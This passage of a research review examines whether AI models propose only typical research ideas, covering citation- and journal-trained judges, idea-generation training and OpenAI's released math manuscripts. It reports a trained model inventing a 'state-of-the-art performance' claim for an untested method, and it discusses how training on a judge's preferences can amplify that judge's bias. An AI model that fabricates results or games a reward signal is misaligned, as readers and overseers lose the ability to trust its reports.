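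The results suggest that a model can match many published ideas and still write weak proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas of any model but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. It also scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the difference between these two is large. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that vague proposals are easier to match because they leave out details that could differ.

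The researchers say that a higher or lower score doesn't imply better or worse research. The score is useful for showing whether models anticipate a community's choices. It would be a poor target for training a model to be more ambitious, because the easiest way to raise it would be to propose what most people are already about to do.

### Stronger models

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Four of Tang and Yang's five models were open-weight, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. Their budget limited them to 2,400 runs of GPT-5.4, all with starting papers from 2022. *IdeaTaste* used several small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, partly to include models that current research agents run on.

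The results for the models tested are mixed. GPT-5.4 was the only model in Tang and Yang's study whose ideas equalled the later human papers in estimated impact (0.472 against 0.464). But its ideas had the lowest breadth of any model (0.518) and stayed closer to the starting papers than the open-weight models' ideas did. In the other study, reviewers rated the five more recent models well above Llama 4 Scout, though these models matched fewer human ideas than it did. Stronger models might therefore write proposals that reviewers like better without exploring more widely.

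*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. This suggests that strong models still had trouble recognising what experts value, but it is only weak evidence about how well they write proposals, which is a different task from judging them.

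### What remains of the claim that models copy the typical paper

A model could copy the typical paper by repeating common specific ideas, or by proposing the common kind of project with new details. *IdeaTaste* provides evidence against the first. It compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals for automated research with papers from 2025 or earlier, using the same headings and weights as before. Between 4.2% and 6.3% of the proposals' content had a match in an earlier paper, compared with 10.3% for the human papers of 2026. For approaches, the figures were at most 0.5% for the proposals and 3.4% for the human papers.

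This result doesn't mean the proposals are more original than the papers. The prompt excluded restating or "incrementally tuning" an earlier paper and required agents to explain how their proposals differed from the closest papers. Human researchers also often continue their own earlier projects, which raises their overlap. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model only repeats ideas it has read.

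The evidence fits the second kind of copying better. Most of the ideas in Tang and Yang's study were new methods for existing questions, and most of the *IdeaTaste* proposals were also methods. A proposal to improve a known system in a slightly unusual way would match no later paper but would still be a typical machine learning project. Matching measures whether two projects are the same, so proposals can score low and still be as modest as the average paper, or more modest.

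Two changes would let these comparisons test ambition directly. Tang and Yang could count how many of the later human papers introduce a new question, which would show whether 10.5% is unusually low. The *IdeaTaste* researchers could remove results from the human abstracts and ask reviewers how much difference each project would make if it worked, separately from how likely it is to work.

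## Training models to recognise and propose high-impact work

Asking reviewers how much each project would matter is slow and expensive. For finished projects, citation counts and the journal of publication offer a rough substitute. In 2026 several groups trained models on this data. Their experiments bear on the last step of the imitation argument, that later training does not correct a model's modest ideas. They also help to distinguish judging which of two ideas will matter more from proposing an idea that matters, two abilities that people often treat as one.

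### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* starts with judging papers. It uses 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv by the end of 2024 and pairs those from the same field and period when one had received significantly more citations than the other. This gave 720,341 pairs in computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. Without matching by field and period, a model could have done well just by picking the older paper or the one from the field with more citations.

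The trained model, Scientific Judge, read the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasoned in writing, and named the one it expected to have more citations. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.58, and each wrong one scores about −1.73. Training then makes the reasoning in right answers more likely and that in wrong answers less likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting version.

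For the main test, the researchers showed the judge 1,000 new pairs, each in both orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and for GPT-5.4, which had none of this training.

| Model | All fields | Computer science only | Papers from 2025, all fields |
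|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 58.1% | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| 4B, after training | 77.3% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| 30B, before training | 69.7% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| 30B, after training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4, without this training | 81.6% | 87.5% | |

The trained 30B model beat GPT-5.4 by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. In computer science, it lost to GPT-5.4 and to two other large models. So the training mostly brought small models up to the level that large ones reach without it.

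The small models also improved on tasks outside their training. A 30B judge trained only on computer science pairs improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The judge trained on all fields improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR submissions had the higher review scores. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no link between scores and citations among accepted papers, so this second improvement probably comes largely from telling weak submissions from good ones.

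### Memory and fashion

A model may identify which paper became famous because its training text discussed that paper. This could have affected the published comparison with GPT-5.4, which covers papers from 2024 or earlier. Memory is a poor explanation for the gains from training, though, because they persisted on papers that appeared after the small models were released.

The judge may also have learned which topics are popular. In one published example, it correctly chose a new training algorithm over a method for generating training data, partly on the grounds that algorithms last while ways of producing data change quickly. That reasoning is sensible, but it concerns the topic more than the paper. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers tested 245 pairs of papers on similar topics and 541 pairs linked to the same academic. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points,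 compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Topics and reputations may therefore explain some of the gain, but not most of it.

### A judge trained on journals

Citations also arrive late and partly reflect prestige. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) raised this objection in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* and used journal tiers instead. For each of eight social sciences, they and other experts sorted journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. They reduced every article to a short pitch of its research question and theoretical framing, without methods or results. Models then learned to predict the tier from the pitch alone, using 2,094 to 5,593 examples per field.

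The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025. The best trained model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited people to sort the same 120 pitches.

| Who sorted the management pitches | Correct |
|---|---|
| Eleven large models without this training, average | 31.1% |
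| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 4,479 pitches | 59.2% |

This does not mean that a small model judges ideas better than an editor. The correct answer for each pitch is the tier of the journal that published the article, and a model can learn from thousands of examples which subjects and theories a journal favours, whether or not those make an idea good. The editors barely agreed with one another on the exact tier, and their majority vote leaves out 31 pitches on which they tied. If editors prefer safe projects, a model trained on their decisions will learn that preference.

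The large models did poorly partly because they rated nearly all ideas favourably, even though they could rank them fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management articles in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three of the large models were right 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 improved from 76.0% to 84.3% on this task after training on single pitches.

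Gong and colleagues found that training a model to name the tier directly worked better than rewarding it for correct written reasoning, which reached 40.3% in management. The citation judge learned well from rewarded reasoning, but it had about 160 times as many examples. Gong and colleagues also trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it rated too many of them exceptional. They think the standard for the top tier has risen since, which means a judge of this kind has to be retrained as its field changes.

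### Novelty and untried proposals

Models do worse at recognising work that departs from the literature. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to score 300 papers from six fields, none of them computer science. The models' scores for conceptual innovation, novelty of content and disruptiveness had close to zero correlation with the reference scores, even when the models could look up bibliographic data.

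The reference scores are partly to blame, and a model that disagrees with them could be right. Gao and colleagues calculated the scores from formulas, not expert opinion, and the disruptiveness score uses the disruption index, which is sensitive to gaps in citation databases. The number of authors and countries behind a paper makes up 10.1% of the overall score, slightly more than disruptiveness at 8.9%. These weights come from 998 papers in quantum physics.

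Untried proposals are harder to judge than published papers because they have no results or reputation. In Baig and colleagues' study of AI safety proposals, Claude Fable 5 fell 17 points short of the estimated agreement among researchers. The study had only 92 pairs, but its margin of error of about ten points is too small to explain the gap. The pairs may have been closer in quality than the citation pairs, which were chosen to differ widely in citations. Even so, the gap suggests that some of models' skill at judging published papers depends on clues that proposals lack.

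### Knowing what a field values

GPT-5.4 can usually tell a highly cited paper from a less cited one, yet its own ideas were the least varied of any model's in Tang and Yang's comparison. Some of what it knows about good research evidently doesn't influence its proposals. This makes it hard to believe a simple version of the imitation argument, in which models propose modest work because they learned what research is typical but not what is valued.

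People show the same gap, but a model has another reason for it. When someone asks for an idea, the model writes a plausible proposal. It does not have to write several, compare them and throw most away unless the prompt or its training calls for that.

This changes the claim needed in step 4. If models had no sense of what matters, later training would have to teach it. If they have that sense but don't use it, training only needs to reward proposals that the model itself would judge important, which is easier. However, a sense of what gets cited is different from a sense of what is ambitious, as the success of Adam shows.

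### Teaching a model to propose

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* attempts this transfer directly. The researchers gave a second model, Scientific Thinker, the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and asked for a follow-up idea with high potential impact. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, and the 4B judge compared them all in pairs. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Training on 4,000 papers favoured ideas with higher rewards.

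To test the result, the researchers had the trained and untrained versions each propose one idea per paper for 200 new papers. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea had more potential impact. The researchers repeated the test with 200 papers from August to December 2025, after the training period.

| Contest | Papers from January to July | Papers from August to December |
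|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model against its untrained version | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Trained 4B model against its untrained version | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 30B model trained with an ordinary 4B judge, against its untrained version | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained 30B model against three large models, average | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Untrained 30B model against the same three, average | 30.3% | 27.8% |

The judge in the third row was the same 4B model before it was trained on citations, and it still produced most of the gain. Measured from the 50% expected in an evenly matched contest, this judge accounts for 23 of 31.5 points on the earlier papers and 20.5 of 33 on the later ones. The citations added the rest. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding whatever language models like in an idea, and language models also decided the final vote. The three large models in the last two rows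 also voted on contests that included their own ideas.

The researchers acknowledge that no human rated the ideas or tested them by experiment. The sample they print is also fairly ordinary. The starting paper argued that models trained on checked answers may struggle to exceed their earlier abilities, and the trained model proposed a bonus for solutions that the original model would rarely produce. That could be useful, but it changes one term in an existing method, the kind of proposal that asking for a follow-up encourages.

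Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that a judge trained on pairs of unrelated papers may learn about popular topics and the phrasing of results, and they designed their training to avoid this. They had a language model extract the research goal and idea, but not the findings, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. They then used half of the data to train a reward model to predict the level from the goal and idea together. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing.

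The other half trained a version of Qwen3-8B to produce ideas, in two stages. In the first, the model learned by imitation to reproduce the idea that a paper's authors had for a given goal. In the second, it earned a higher reward when the reward model predicted more citations for its idea. Three OpenAI models then judged, for 7,472 goals, whether the model's idea had impact relative to the original paper's idea.

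| Judge | Before training | After imitating papers | After the citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

Imitating papers seems to have made little consistent difference to the ideas, while a reward for predicted citations clearly moved them towards what all three judges preferred. By majority vote, imitation made the ideas slightly worse, but two of the three judges thought they had improved. GPT-4o effectively decided the majority vote, because GPT-4.1 approved so many ideas and GPT-5.1 so few. The result is also not clear support for the imitation argument because the papers were not typical. Kale and colleagues had balanced them across the five citation levels, and 17% were in the highest.

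The evaluators may have preferred detail. Kale and colleagues describe the final model's ideas as more concrete, with clearer components and steps. One of their samples proposes a method for detecting fake faces in a face recognition system. It names a new architecture with several modules and includes the claim that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. The model generated this claim even though the training descriptions were supposed to exclude results. A single sample can't show how often this happens, but it is an awkward outcome for a method meant to produce better ideas than the typical paper.

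The design also gives the model a research goal that some researcher already chose, so the model can learn a better way to reach that goal but gets no training in choosing one. This kind of citation training therefore can't correct the tendency Tang and Yang measured, in which nine out of ten ideas kept an existing question.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Training a model to propose ideas that a judge prefers can turn the judge's slight preference for fashionable topics into a strong one in the model. Suppose half of the model's ideas are fashionable, and the judge prefers a fashionable idea to an unfashionable one 60% of the time but otherwise has no preference. In a tournament, the fashionable ideas win 55% of their comparisons on average and the others win 45%. Training on these results makes fashionable ideas more common, and further rounds continue the shift as long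 as the judge keeps its preference. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect, and without it nearly all of the ideas could end up fashionable.

This would be a systematic shift towards whatever the judge slightly overrates, rather than mode copying. The win rates in both experiments would still rise, because they compare ideas in pairs and don't measure how alike the whole set has become. Applying Chen and colleagues' labels to the ideas before and after training would show whether the range had narrowed. An experimenter could also give the judge pairs of ideas that differ only in a fashionable word and see whether the word affects its choice.

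### Training on checked outcomes

Rewards based on checking the work itself avoid this problem. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, lets a computer verify each step of an argument, and the result does not depend on how common the argument is among mathematicians. Training can therefore lead a model to use a rare technique often if it produces valid proofs, although the model has to try it occasionally first.

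The largest public display of what such models can do came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI seems not to have explained how it trained the model. Rewards for checked answers probably played a large part, since the researchers who built its earlier model for olympiad problems described reinforcement learning when Scientific American asked about its training.

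Most of the manuscripts still need independent review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and OpenAI revised 14 more. Lean proofs accompany about 42% of the main results, or roughly 150 computer-checked results if each family has one main result. Specialists must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and that nobody had already solved the problem.

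Even with many failures, this would be hard to explain if the system were limited to the average mathematician's ability. However, it is evidence about how well AI solves problems, and the complaint about AI research ideas concerns which problems it chooses.

### Who chose the problems

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (August 2026) are AI agents that work on making AI systems behave as intended. People chose the problems, so the agents did not have to decide whether a question was worth asking.

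In the OpenAI case, it is less clear who posed the problems. Mathematicians posed the most famous ones, including a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s and that the release claims to solve, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But some of the other questions are so specific, or run so much against what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model did. OpenAI has not published its prompts and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), did not answer a reporter's question on this point.

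OpenAI staff picked out the results that seemed most important, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). If the model wrote some of the questions, the published ones are those it could answer and employees found interesting. After that selection, a model that wrote a thousand dull questions and ten good ones could look like an excellent judge of problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to release the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. He wants this for the sake of open science, but the list would also help to show what kinds of question the model was working on.

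Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board judges whether they are notable, and a computer checks the solutions. The collection accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can verify.

In machine learning, the same need could push models back towards benchmarks, since the quickest way to check an idea is usually to score it on an existing test. A model rewarded for such scores might never propose a question that has no test. Alexander Wei, one of the OpenAI researchers in the olympiad interview, expected the tasks that matter for more general AI to be more loosely specified and harder to mark as right or wrong.

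Researchers could test whether a model trained on checked outcomes chooses good problems by asking it for open questions in a subfield, mixing these with questions from specialists, and having other specialists rate the importance of each without knowing its source. The raters would need to finish before anyone tried to solve the questions, so that a successful answer could not inflate a question's rating.
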